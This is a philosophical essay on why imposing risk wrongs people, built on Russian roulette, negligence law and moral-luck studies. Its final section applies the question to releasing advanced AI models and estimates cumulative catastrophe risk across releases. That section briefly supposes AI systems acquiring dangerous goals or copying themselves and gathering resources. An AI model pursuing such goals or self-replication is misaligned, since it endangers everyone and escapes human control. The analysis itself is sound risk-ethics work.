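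Even if risks do remove options, the number of options lost is a poor measure of how serious a risk is. A comment on Sebok's review compares two threats to someone sitting in a chair. In the first, a gunman aims so that the shot will kill her only if she sits still. In the second, a contraption will kill her if she moves at all. The gun removes only the option of sitting still, while the contraption removes every other option. But if she plans to stay in her chair, the gun is clearly the more serious threat. Probability causes a similar problem. Oberdiek says a risk matters because it creates the possibility of harm. A trap that works once in 200 times creates that possibility just as much as one that works every other time, so the two should reduce autonomy equally, even though the second is a hundred times more dangerous.

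The account also has trouble with the sleeping B, who is not choosing anything when A pulls the trigger. Bowen asks what valuable option the game takes from him. Placani imagines someone firing at a person in a coma, and Bowen discusses babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. None of them has much autonomy to lose, but playing roulette on them would be just as wrong. Placani also says that someone who survives an attempted murder is more likely to complain that somebody tried to kill her than that she lost the option of stepping to the left.

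Rowe's blank is a problem here too. Oberdiek describes the autonomy he has in mind as non-material, so he could say that Beth can restrict Adam's autonomy without affecting him physically, just as a friend can betray you without your ever knowing. Rowe answers that a trap makes a path unsafe because there really is a trap on it, whereas a blank leaves Adam's bench as safe as it was. Oberdiek may still have found one of several reasons why risks are objectionable. Placani agrees that it is wrong to restrict people's autonomy in this way but doubts that this is the main thing wrong with shooting at them.

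### Being at someone's mercy

Seth Lazar offers a variation on the autonomy account. He thinks that the more people depend on luck to escape harm, the less control they have over their lives. In the bedroom case, though, B depends on A as well as on luck. B is in danger only because A felt like playing, and B has no say in it.

Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm base their explanation on this kind of power. In republican political philosophy, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases and nobody can restrain him. A kind master dominates his slave even if he never gives an order. On this explanation, A wrongs B by exercising dominating power over him, whether or not the chamber is loaded.

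*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in December 2018 were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars, throwing rocks at them and even waving guns. They were protesting against trials of a self-driving taxi service, partly because they feared that the cars made the streets unsafe. A car had nearly hit one resident's ten-year-old son. The comparison with roulette is not exact, since a taxi service may benefit the people it endangers. But even if no car ever hit anyone, a resident could object that a company was running an experiment on her street without giving her any control over it.

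Domination explains some cases that autonomy does not. A sleeper, a baby and a person in a coma are all in the power of someone with a gun, whatever options they have. Domination may also help distinguish roulette from making toast, because safety standards and fire regulations limit what B's neighbour may do with his toaster, while only his own whims limit A.

However, A already had this power before he picked up the revolver. If he could have walked into B's room on any night, then he dominated B even on the nights he stayed away. So domination may explain what was wrong with B's situation better than it explains what A added by pulling the trigger. A defender can answer that using such a power is worse than merely having it. That seems right, but then part of the explanation has to be what A used the power to do. The account also fits a drunk driver less naturally than it fits A or a company,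 because a driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian is barely in control of his car and has made no decision about her.

### What A could say to B

Rahul Kumar, a contractualist in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon, starts from the idea that people owe each other justifications. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) sets out Scanlon's test in detail. Under this test, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply the test, one compares the objections that individuals could make to different principles. A principle that allowed people to play roulette on sleepers for fun would expose B to a serious danger of death. A principle that forbade it would deprive A of some entertainment. B's objection is far stronger, so A cannot justify his game to B.

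Kumar distinguishes two kinds of reasons people can give. Instrumental reasons concern what someone stands to gain or lose if others are allowed to act in a certain way. Intrinsic reasons concern the significance of allowing a type of conduct, whatever its consequences. B could complain that the game might kill him, and also that he has to live under rules that let other people use his life as a toy. The second complaint would make sense even if no one ever got shot. In an earlier article, Kumar describes the wrong in terms of legitimate expectations: B is entitled to expect A to behave in certain ways, and A disappoints that expectation by playing.

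This handles several cases that are difficult for the other explanations. Contractualists ask what anyone in a certain position would normally have reason to want, rather than what actual people happen to want. Their explanation can therefore include the baby on the plane and the person in a coma, and it doesn't let the thrill-seeker's tastes determine whether a risk to everyone else is wrong. It should also cover the blank, because on the evidence Beth had, she could not justify her act to Adam any better than if the round had been live.

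Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. Endörfer uses the example of people who live under flight paths and never fly. Ten million of them each face a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. On average ten will be severely injured, and at least one almost certainly will be. Ex ante contractualists, including Kumar, look at each person's position before anything has happened. They discount the injury by its improbability and conclude that the benefits of flying outweigh it. Ex post contractualists reason that somebody will be hurt and give that person's injury its full weight, which seems to rule out air travel. Kumar would allow flying provided airlines take due care and anyone hurt has a claim to compensation.

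Endörfer thinks Kumar is not entitled to the second condition. Suppose debris hits Jeb, an Amish farmer, and he loses an arm. If his injury counted for only a millionth of its weight when people decided to permit flying, the same reasoning supports only a millionth of the compensation. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection and prefers the ex post version, which he argues would not forbid as much as its critics fear. He applies it only to foreseeable harms, which at least one person is almost certain to suffer. He also describes these as cases where each of *n* people faces a risk of about one in *n*, but as with the chemical in the river, that gives only about a 63% chance that anyone gets hurt.

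The ex post version differs from the harm-based view because it depends on the outcome people should expect when they decide what to permit, not on who actually gets hurt. So on either version, A's game can be wrong before anyone knows whether the gun will fire. A one-in-six chance of killing one person does not make a death foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, but he accepts that an ex post contractualist may discount harms in such cases. Even a heavily discounted death outweighs A's enjoyment.

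A critic could also say that the contractualist explanation is roundabout. B can reject the principle because it would put his life in danger, so we could simply say that the danger makes the game wrong, without mentioning justification. The contractualist answers that B also faces some danger when his neighbour makes toast, yet has no complaint about it. B has a complaint against A because A owed him a justification for the danger and could not have given one. This helps to explain why A wronged B in particular and did not merely act badly. But the critic is right that much of B's objection comes from how bad it would be for him to die.

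### Because killing would be wrong

People who have never read philosophy would probably say that A's game was wrong because he could have killed B. Tom Parr and Adam Slavny try to turn this answer into a theory, which they call the Buck Passing Account. They claim that risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. If killing B would be wrong because it would violate his right to life, then the game is wrong because it makes a violation of that right more likely. If killing B would be wrong because he wants to live, then the game is wrong because it makes A more likely to frustrate that desire. The account does not depend on any particular theory of why killing is wrong.

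Maheshwari thinks the approach is broadly correct and adds some evidence for it. Other things being equal, the worse an act would be, the worse it is to risk it. For example, it is worse to risk killing someone than to risk bruising him. This remains true if the gun is a fake and the risk is only evidence-relative, which is hard to explain if the wrong has to consist in an effect on the victim. She also thinks that without some such connection between harming and risking harm, a ban on harming would not lead to the paralysis problem.

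But she finds two faults in Parr and Slavny's version. First, an act is sometimes wrong partly because of the agent's intention. If A intends to kill B, that intention may be part of what makes the roulette wrong, but pulling the trigger doesn't make the intention more probable, because A already has it. The account handles intentions only in unusual cases, as when someone tosses a coin to decide whether to form one. Second, she objects that raising the probability of killing someone is simply what it means to risk killing him, so Parr and Slavny may be saying only that risking is wrong because it is risking. They admit that their account relies on a basic moral fact and is difficult to defend by independent argument.

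On Maheshwari's replacement, which she calls the Simple Account, the general moral fact that killing is wrong grounds the wrongness of risking a killing. That is, the risk is wrong because killing is wrong, though not in a causal sense. Thomson had rejected this sort of explanation. She argued that if the chamber is empty, A did not harm B, so nobody can cite the fact that he harmed B to show that he infringed a right. Maheshwari agrees that there is no such particular fact, but she appeals to the general fact that killing is wrong, which holds whether or not A kills anyone. She compares A to someone who attempts murder and fails. We explain why the attempt was wrong by saying that murder is wrong, even though nobody died. She does not claim that risking is a kind of trying, since people can risk things they do not intend to bring about.

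The Simple Account deals easily with the blank, the baby and the sleeper, but it doesn't make clear why the wrongness of killing should count against an act that is not a killing. Maheshwari seems to rely on a basic moral connection here, much as Parr and Slavny do. Making toast also carries a small risk of killing somebody, so on her account there is presumably a pro tanto reason against it too. Something else has to explain why pleasure can outweigh the reason against making toast but can't justify the low-risk roulette that Smith describes.

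The account is also mainly about acting wrongly, but the disagreement over the empty chamber is about whether A wronged B. A defender of the harm-based view could agree that A acted wrongly because killing is wrong and still deny that B has any complaint. Maheshwari could extend her account by saying that killing B would wrong B, and that risking his death therefore wrongs him too, but the harm-based view rejects this step. However, she regards Unificationism as compatible with the other approach, so A's game could be wrong both because killing is wrong and because playing it was disrespectful or an abuse of power.

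### The same risk from a falling rock

Suppose B faces the same one-in-six chance of dying in his sleep, but from a rock on the hillside above his house. The rock comes loose in the night, misses the house, and B never finds out. Nobody has wronged him, but some of the explanations attribute the wrong of imposing a risk to a feature that is also present here. Apart from one remark by Placani, this comparison is an inference from the explanations, whose defenders focus mainly on what people do to one another.

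On Finkelstein's explanation, an unwanted risk is a harm. B would want to avoid the rock as much as the revolver, so he would suffer the same harm in both cases. As with Bowen's falling tree, the harm does not need an agent. Finkelstein could say that people especially dislike being endangered by other people, and many probably do. But if they dislike it because they think it is wrong, their dislike cannot be what makes it wrong. Bowen makes a similar point about desires in general, arguing that a wish to avoid risk cannot explain why risk matters morally if people have the wish only because they think risk matters morally.

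Oberdiek's explanation has the same result. A path below a crumbling cliff is as unsafe as a path with a trap on it, and an asteroid on course for a city closes off more options than a revolver could. Raz thinks autonomy also requires freedom from coercion and manipulation, which only agents can threaten, but Oberdiek's argument concerns the range of safe options. Oberdiek and Finkelstein can still say that A wrongs B and the rock does not, because A had a duty not to cause this loss, but the loss would be the same in both cases.

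Placani's explanation does need an agent, since she says that no one can violate another person's dignity without a wrongful action. A rock may kill B, but it cannot treat him as a mere target. Domination needs an agent too, so the sea does not dominate sailors, because it does not decide whether to drown them. Kumar's explanation would require B to demand a justification from the rock, which makes no sense. If a government knew about the rock and could have secured it, B might well demand a justification from the government, but he would then be complaining about its failure to protect him.

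Unificationism also applies only to agents, since only an agent can do wrong by killing. Whether that wrong adds anything to the danger depends on why killing is wrong. If it is wrong only because of what the victim loses, then B faces the same loss from the rock as from A's game, and the only difference is that A was responsible for the danger. If killing is wrong partly because the killer disregards the victim's rights or worth, then A's game also threatened B with being killed with that disregard, which a rock cannot show.

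## The view that only harm wrongs people

Suppose A plays Russian roulette on B, and C does the same to D, with the same odds and for the same frivolous reason. Only C's gun fires. It would be odd to think that A deserves less blame than C for deciding to pull the trigger. But D is dead, whereas B wakes up with his body, belongings and plans unaffected. On the harm-based view, A and C are equally culpable, meaning equally blameworthy for the state of mind in which they acted, but only C has wronged anyone.

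Most explanations in the previous section try to identify something that A did to B by pulling the trigger. On the harm-based view, there is nothing to identify, because an act can be blameworthy without having a victim. If a thief sneaks out of a restaurant with an umbrella and discovers at home that it is his own, he is as blameworthy as a successful thief, but no owner has a complaint against him. Similarly, we can blame A for being willing to kill B for fun without supposing that B lost anything.

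The view also makes the paralysis problem much easier to solve. Making toast infringes nobody's rights unless it starts a fire, so we don't need a sliding scale, a threshold or a theory of normalcy to explain why it is permissible. A also owes B no compensation when no harm occurs.

The case is less clear when A's well-maintained toaster does start a fire and kills B. If every harm wrongs its victim, A has wronged B despite being perfectly careful. If a harm wrongs its victim only when it comes from an unjustified risk, A has not wronged B, but we again need a line between justified and unjustified risks. That line would be no easier to draw, although it would matter only after something had gone wrong.

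The harm-based view is a claim about risks, so it does not imply that every wrong is a harm. Someone who reads a diary without permission has actually invaded its owner's privacy, even if no harm results, whereas A only might have killed B. Heidi Hurd, a legal philosopher and the view's most determined defender, wrote in 1994 that unjustifiably causing harm may be the most common kind of wrong but is not the only kind.

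### Hurd's case against wrongful risks

Hurd's best-known statement of the view is *The Deontology of Negligence* (1996), which attacks theories that locate the wrong of negligence in creating a risk. Adar and Perry's *Negligence Without Harm* (2022) reconstructs her argument before rejecting it. On their reconstruction, she argues that legal responsibility requires a culpable state of mind and a bad act, and that lawyers understand bad acts in terms of what they cause. A risk, on this argument, is a calculation somebody makes about the future, not a thing in the world like a chair or a table, so a person who has only created a risk has not yet done the bad act.

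Someone might reply that there are separate duties against culpable risk-taking, even if it isn't wrongdoing. Hurd answers that an absolute ban on creating risks would restrict people's freedom far too much. This is the paralysis problem again, used here as an argument for the harm-based view. Adar and Perry respond that theorists who want to prohibit risks have in mind flexible rules that can balance competing interests. Hurd's answer therefore works only against people who think these duties can have no exceptions.

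Hurd argues that treating risks as wrongs is circular, as is treating them as harms, and Placani gives the same answer to both charges. McCarthy's theory does not seem circular either, because he defends a right against risks of harm, and we can define harm without mentioning wrongs.

Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, develop the argument through an American case. An employee of the Long Island Railroad helped a passenger onto a moving train, and the passenger dropped a package of fireworks, which exploded and knocked over some scales. The scales injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing further along the platform. In 1928 New York's highest court decided she had no claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that people's rights in such cases are rights against unreasonable risks, and that the employee had done nothing that appeared to endanger her. Judge William Andrews dissented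 because he thought a claim depends on whom a careless person in fact injures.

Hurd and Moore agree with Andrews on this point. (Adar and Perry quote them as if they thought the wrong in negligence is risking harm, but the quoted sentence summarizes Cardozo's position.) Hurd and Moore begin with the duty not to kill, which they think holds however good the consequences of killing would be. A government can justify building skyscrapers or raising a speed limit, even though this puts people at risk of death, but it cannot justify intentionally killing someone for a similar benefit. They infer that the duty not to kill is not a duty against risking death.

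Raising a speed limit differs from murder both because the deaths are uncertain and because nobody intends them. The benefits of a road may justify building it even if a driver later unintentionally kills someone on it. So this comparison may show only that intended deaths are harder to justify than unintended ones.

Hurd and Moore's main argument is that, if the world is deterministic, a risk exists only relative to what somebody knows. When A pulls the trigger, it is already settled that the gun will not fire, even if someone who doesn't know this puts the risk at one in six. In their view, then, "hitting" someone with a risk does nothing to him. A person who ignores what he knows, or fails to notice what he should, is culpable, but he has not yet violated anyone's rights.

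Adar and Perry reply that an unreasonable risk is an objective threat, which a claimant has to establish with evidence, because the law does not protect people from imaginary dangers. This is a natural reply for asbestos in a workshop, but it would not help Adam, because Beth's blank round posed a risk to him only relative to her evidence. The reply also assumes that there can be objective chances in a world where everything that happens is already settled, and Hurd and Moore deny that there can be.

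A better reply is that imposing a risk may wrong someone even if risk depends entirely on what someone knows. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes, yet most people think liars wrong those they lie to. Rowe agrees that risks are not harms but thinks Beth still wrongs Adam. Hurd could answer that a lie wrongs its hearer only if it deceives him. She would then need a reason that does not already assume that only results can wrong people.

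### When the wrong happens

Critics may doubt that a duty not to cause harm can guide anyone. C can't know whether he will kill D until the gun fires, and it seems unfair to hold people to duties they could not have known they were breaking.

Hurd and Moore answer that when the employee helped the passenger, it was already a fact that doing so would injure Palsgraf. The later injury made the earlier act wrong. This need puzzle only those who think, as Aristotle did, that there are not yet any facts about events such as tomorrow's sea battle. On this account, C wrongs D when he pulls the trigger, not when the bullet arrives.

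A duty not to cause harm also gives as much warning as a duty not to risk it. To follow either duty, C has to make the same estimate of how likely his act is to hurt somebody. Neither A nor C can know whether he is about to wrong someone, but each has an excellent reason not to play.

Smith takes the fact that the state may punish A as evidence that A infringed a right, but this account gives Hurd and Moore another explanation. They argue that when a state punishes people for risks alone, it punishes them for being culpable, not for wronging a victim. Frightening someone with a gun is different, because fear disrupts a person's life and is a kind of harm. Neither answer requires B to have a complaint about the night he slept through.

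The explanation works well for A, who knew what he was doing, but it is harder to extend to a driver who never notices that he is drifting toward a pedestrian. Hurd (2016) argues in *The Innocence of Negligence* that nobody has shown such inadvertence to be blameworthy, and that making people pay for the injuries it causes is a form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. If we combine this with the harm-based view, a driver who drifts toward a pedestrian without noticing, but doesn't hit her, has neither wronged her nor done anything that deserves blame. Many people who accept the harm-based view of roulette will hesitate to accept this conclusion.

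### A middle position

According to Placani, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the Perry of Adar and Perry) holds that a risk of harm is never a harm but may still be a wrong, so his papers on risk and responsibility support Hurd less than they first appear to. His argument about secondary interests concerns only the claim that risk is never a harm, and Placani objects that it assumes what he has to prove.

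Even if Perry is right about harm, the harm-based view does not follow. It also requires the premise that a risky act can wrong people only by harming them, and he does not seem to accept this. Adar and Perry cite him as a critic of Hurd who rejects her arguments on grounds similar to their own. They also credit him with an account of responsibility based on avoidability, the capacity to foresee a harm and do something about it. A and C both had that capacity, so avoidability alone can explain why C is responsible for D's death, but not why A did nothing to B.

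### What courts require

The common law of negligence matches the harm-based view almost exactly. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by acting carelessly, that she suffered harm, and that his carelessness caused it. If she was not harmed, she has no case. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, and an American appeals court remarked in 1997 that speeding is wrongful but "not tortious, if no one is injured".

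Adar and Perry illustrate the rule with the case of Michael Buckley, a railroad pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected both claims, partly because he had no symptoms. In 2008 Oregon's highest court rejected a smoker's suit against a tobacco company over her increased risk of lung cancer, holding that a threat of future harm is not enough.

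Courts do sometimes award damages for a risk. If a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 25%, some courts will award her 15% of the damages for the whole injury. But judges developed this rule for patients who did not recover, because it was hard to prove that negligence was the cause. It would not help B, who is well.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, defend the usual rule. Criminal law recognizes inchoate crimes, such as attempts and conspiracies, which someone can commit without completing what he set out to do. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that there are no inchoate torts. They see tort law as a system of civil recourse, which gives the victim of a wrong a way to act against the person who wronged her, so someone who hasn't yet been injured has no wrong to respond to.

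They also deny that a heightened risk of illness is itself the injury. In their view, the duty in negligence is to take care not to injure people, rather than to avoid creating risks of injury. They allow for some claims like Buckley's, but on different grounds. Fear of a genuine physical threat resembles the old tort of assault, in which one person makes another expect a blow. Paying for medical checks is a protective measure that a court can order before an injury develops, rather than compensation for an existing injury.

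Adar and Perry want courts to abolish the harm requirement. Their boldest argument is that the present law contradicts itself. A defendant breaches his duty when he acts carelessly, before any harm occurs. If breaching a duty to someone violates her right, the wrong is complete at that point. Yet courts act as if she has not been wronged until she is hurt.

This argument depends on what the duty is. If it is a duty to keep risks to a reasonable level, as Adar and Perry think, then a careless driver breaches it whether or not he hits anyone, and the law does look incoherent. But we could also describe it as a duty not to injure people through carelessness. A careful driver who hits a child does not breach that duty, and neither does a careless driver who misses her. This description fits the decisions courts make, so the contradiction may come only from how lawyers use the word "breach", which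 they would have to stop applying to mere carelessness.

The comparison with other civil wrongs is more persuasive, because many of them do not require harm. A landowner can sue a trespasser who did no damage, and people can sue for libel, false imprisonment or breach of contract without proving a loss. Adar and Perry conclude that courts should require harm for compensation but not for a claim. A defender of the harm-based view can reply that in each of these cases the defendant did something to the claimant. The trespasser entered the claimant's land, whereas the bullet never entered B's body. But the comparison shows that a court could recognise a wrong without finding an injury to compensate.

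Ernest Weinrib, another tort theorist, defends the harm requirement differently. He admits that luck determines which of the people a careless person endangers will get hurt, but he thinks the injury singles out one of them as the person to whom the wrongdoer is answerable. Adar and Perry respond that the duty of care has already done this. If A owed B care, the two were connected before either knew what was in the chamber.

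Goldberg and Zipursky also worry about freedom. If people could sue over every unreasonable risk, nobody would have room to make harmless mistakes, and the system might become intolerable. In 2000 the appeals court that had made the remark about speeding said that a pedestrian does not have a claim against every driver who might hit him. Adar and Perry reply that the standard of reasonable care already balances one person's freedom against another's safety, so nobody needs a further freedom to be careless. Their reply seems right about what drivers may do, but it doesn't follow that everyone near the road should be able to sue them.

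For the same reason, the law of negligence is weaker evidence for the harm-based view than it first appears. Courts could refuse to hear B's case because such cases would be expensive, numerous and hard to prove, even if A had wronged him. On Goldberg and Zipursky's theory, there is not yet any wrong to answer for. This supports the harm-based view more directly, but it is a theory of one branch of law, not of morality in general.

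### Crimes without an injury

Criminal courts can convict people who have injured no one. Adar and Perry mention New York's offence of reckless endangerment, which a person commits by recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury to someone else. A could be guilty of this even though B slept through the game. If the gun had fired, prosecutors could have charged him with killing B, which carries a much heavier penalty.

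The offence does not show that the person endangered has a complaint of his own, though it seems to favour the completed-wrong view because its definition mentions another person and requires no harm. The state brings criminal prosecutions, and it can have good reasons to punish people who have not wronged any individual. Hurd and Moore would treat endangerment as an offence of culpability. Someone could also support the offence simply because it deters people from playing roulette.

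A better test is to ask who should get to forgive A. Suppose that B hears about the game a year later and says he doesn't mind. If A wronged him, his forgiveness should carry some special weight, as it would if A had stolen his watch. If A was only culpable, B's opinion matters no more than a stranger's. Most people would probably want to hear from B first, which is some evidence for the completed-wrong view. The existence of the offence does not settle the matter, because a prosecutor can go ahead whether or not the person at risk forgives the defendant.

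### The same act, a different chamber

The most common objection to the harm-based view is that A and C made the same choice with the same information. The only difference was the position of a bullet that neither could see or control, so it seems unfair that only C wronged someone. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made well known. Moral luck occurs when our assessment of a person depends partly on something he could not control.

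Hurd's distinction answers part of the objection. Luck affects what A and C have each done to another person, but not how much blame they deserve, and it is not obvious that what we do to others should be under anyone's control. Suppose two borrowers post their repayments on the same day and one letter disappears. Neither is to blame, but only one lender has her money. What people owe each other can depend on how things turn out, even when their conduct is identical.

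The unlucky lender is still owed money, but it would be harsh to say that the borrower has wronged her. So the example shows that luck can affect what one person owes another, which is enough to explain why C owes D's family something that A does not owe B. It doesn't show that luck can determine whether C wronged D.

A stronger reply is that the completed-wrong view also leaves room for luck. Suppose that B had got up for a glass of water and A aimed at a pillow under the blankets, thinking it was B. A would have made the same choice on the same evidence, but there would have been nobody in the bed to wrong. Placani's account leaves room for luck too, because she requires the person who imposes a risk to succeed in raising the chance of harm, and she grants that this success depends partly on the world. And most people who think that A wronged B also think that C did something further and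 worse by killing D. They already accept moral luck in cases where the gun fires, so they cannot object to it in general.

Someone could avoid the problem by treating the outcome as morally irrelevant. McCarthy comes close, since he thinks A and C infringed the same right, though he still lets the outcome affect compensation and punishment. Hurd and Moore illustrate the more extreme position with the "penal lottery", an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis. If the risk is the wrong, the fitting punishment for A and C is an equal risk of being punished. Each would face a one-in-six chance of a terrible penalty, whether or not his victim died. Hurd and Moore think this proposal is obviously absurd.

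Lewis asked whether we already have such a lottery. Courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, so anyone who attempts murder also gambles with his own sentence. The difference between A's punishment and C's might then be fair, because both took the same gamble. But it would be fair only because the two men had behaved equally badly, and someone on either side of the dispute could accept that they had.

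### What people think about luck

Psychologists have tested whether people judge lucky and unlucky agents differently. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman gave people short stories that separately varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen, and whether anybody got hurt. People's judgments of how wrong or permissible the act was depended mainly on her state of mind, while their judgments of how much blame or punishment she deserved also depended on the harm she caused.

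Hurd thinks that A and C deserve the same blame and that only C's act was wrong. Cushman's participants tended to judge almost the opposite, finding such acts similarly wrong but blaming the unlucky person more.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery suspected that the result depends on how the researcher presents the cases. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), they showed some people a lucky agent and an unlucky one side by side. The vast majority judged the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong, although the outcome had more influence on their views about punishment. Participants who saw only one of the cases were harsher on every question when the outcome was bad, apparently because learning about the harm made them think it had been more likely and the agent more negligent.

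This is a form of hindsight bias. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments on it with 2,043 participants. A harmful outcome again raised people's estimates of the harm's prior probability, along with their judgements of negligence and culpability. Only some of the methods the researchers tried for reducing the bias worked.

These results support Hurd's claim that A and C deserve equal blame, at least when people compare the two cases directly. They count against the claim that only C acted wrongly. They also give us reason to distrust the feeling that a careless driver who kills someone must have been worse than one who doesn't, because that feeling may come from misjudging the odds. Hindsight is less likely to explain our reactions to roulette, where everybody knows the chance was one in six.

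However, these researchers asked about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment, not about whether the person at risk had been wronged. Someone could say that A acted as wrongly as C and still deny that B has a complaint. To test the harm-based view, researchers would have to ask people whether A owes B an apology, or whether B is entitled to forgive A. Even then, the answers would show what people believe about victims, and a philosopher could argue that those beliefs are mistaken.

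### When nobody is left to complain

Extinction seems to create a special problem for the harm-based view. If someone takes an unjustified risk of killing everyone and everyone dies, nobody is left to complain, sue or accept an apology. If the extinction does not happen, the view implies that the risk wronged nobody. So no living person can ever correctly say that the risk wronged her.

Part of this is true of any murder. D can't complain about C either, but nobody concludes that C did him no wrong. After a murder, relatives, prosecutors and judges usually act on the victim's behalf, and after an extinction nobody would be left to do so. But a murder wrongs the victim whether or not anyone takes up the case. If two people were alone on an island and one killed the other, he would have wronged her even if he died the next day and nobody ever found out.

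Hurd and Moore's account of timing also helps, because they think a later harm can make an earlier act wrong from the start. If someone releases a virus that will kill everybody, the release, on their account, wrongs people while they are still alive. But until the virus spreads, those people don't know this and can say only that the release has wronged them if it turns out to be fatal. The completed-wrong view would let them complain unconditionally straight away. That may be a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the harm-based view is incoherent.

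Extinction is a much bigger problem for remedies. Economists who study tort law often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1947. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the size of the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss without it. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it negligently causes faces an expected bill of that amount, so it has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less.

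This reasoning fails if the loss includes everyone who could sue. Suppose a company could spend ten million dollars to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody. The expected loss is about eight million lives, so the precaution is obviously worth the money. But the company's expected liability for that outcome is zero, because there would be no claimants, no court and no company. Making L larger does not change this. Adar and Perry list defendants who can't pay among the reasons why liability after the event fails to prevent accidents, and extinction is the most extreme case of this.

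Compensating people in advance would be awkward on the harm-based view, because they would be paid for a wrong that may never happen. But the view does allow people to protect themselves, because a person can ask a court to stop someone from wronging her without proving that he already has. Adar and Perry want courts to order people to take precautions before their carelessness hurts anyone. Goldberg and Zipursky also accept such orders in some cases, although they deny that a risk is itself a tort.

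## Whether building advanced AI imposes a risk of the wrongful kind

The completed-wrong view condemns only unjustified impositions of risk. Someone who is certain that A wronged B by playing Russian roulette on him may still think that a company building advanced AI is more like a driver who justifiably speeds to hospital with an injured passenger. Whether the risk is justified also matters on versions of the harm-based view that count a harm as a wrong only when it results from an unjustified risk.

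Häggström illustrates the question with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Anyone sane would refuse. Häggström compares this with the choice that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in 2025 over whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He thinks Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back, because the odds of a crash are given in the example but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model, and because the model might endanger eight billion people rather than four. The driver also asks his passengers first, whereas the people the model might endanger were not asked.

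The difference in stakes supports this argument less than it seems to, because the possible benefits of AI are also vastly greater than saving five minutes. Saving five minutes justifies almost no risk of death, so the taxi example already assumes that the risk is unjustified. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the bridge would stay raised for an hour, jumping the gap might be reasonable.

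The example is better at showing that a person can't justify imposing a risk just by sharing it. Unlike A, who points the gun at somebody else, the driver would die in the crash too, just as an AI developer would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Sharing the risk suggests that the driver sincerely thinks the jump is worth it, but his passengers may have good reasons to disagree.

### The atmosphere that could not burn

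OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and humanity survived. Either there was some danger and people were lucky, or GPT-5 was never capable of causing a catastrophe. The same question is clearer for the 1945 Trinity nuclear test, because it could never have ignited the atmosphere.

In the roulette case, the chamber was empty but a loaded one could have come up. The Trinity test could never have caused the feared catastrophe, so it was more like Beth aiming her blank round at Adam. The people in charge imposed no risk of this kind on anyone if risk is objective. If risk is relative to evidence, they imposed a very small one on everyone alive, and whether they wronged people depends on whether the test was important enough to justify it.

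The evidence-relative answer is more plausible. Suppose the physicists' report had put the chance of ignition at one in three, and the test had gone ahead anyway. The atmosphere would have been just as safe, but most people would think those in charge had done something terrible to everyone else. Also, nobody in 1945 could have used the objective reading to decide what to do, since it depends on a fact nobody knew yet.

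*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a case where the evidence was misleading in the other direction. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed. On the evidence-relative reading, it might seem that the designers imposed only the smaller risk they expected.

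A risk can't depend only on the evidence a developer happens to have, because the developer could then make its risks smaller by not looking for them. The available evidence has to include what a careful person would have found out, and a careful person also allows for the chance that her calculations are wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though its 2023 technical report, which describes the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, adds that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström compares this statement with the Trinity physicists' call for further work.

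Estimates of AI risk are more like the physicists' doubts than like the odds in roulette. Someone who gives a new model a 2% chance of ending civilization may mean that she is 2% confident the model is of a dangerous kind, not that the same release would end civilization twice in a hundred tries. If so, the objective risk could be close to zero or close to certainty, and nobody can tell which. If wrongfulness depends on objective risk, nobody could say before a release whether it was wrongful. A developer who owes people a justification therefore has to give it in terms of evidence-relative risk.

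### One release after another

Häggström warns against applying a limit on acceptable risk to one release at a time. Suppose we accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits of a new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe across 35 such releases is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%, even though every release stayed within the limit.

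A right against risks above a certain threshold might miss this even if the threshold applied to everything a company does rather than to each release. Suppose five companies make seven releases each. Each company then imposes a total risk of about 13%, so a threshold of 15% per company would allow all of them to continue.

But the risks are probably not independent if part of the risk comes from ignorance about something the models share. For example, all the companies might use the same training method, and experts might be 2% confident that it gives any sufficiently capable system dangerous goals. If it does, the first such release ends in catastrophe; otherwise all 35 are safe, so the total risk is 2%, not 51%. At the other extreme, if no two releases would go wrong in the same circumstances, the total is 35 times 2%, or 70%. An estimate of 2% for each release, made in advance, is therefore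 compatible with any total from 2% to 70%.

But if a company makes a fresh estimate before each release, knowing that the earlier releases did no harm, and still arrives at 2%, the total is 51% whether or not the risks are independent. This is because the chance of surviving the whole series is the product of the chances of surviving each step, given survival so far. This case seems closer to the real situation, since each generation of models is supposed to be more capable than the last, and the safety of the old ones is therefore only weak evidence about the new one.

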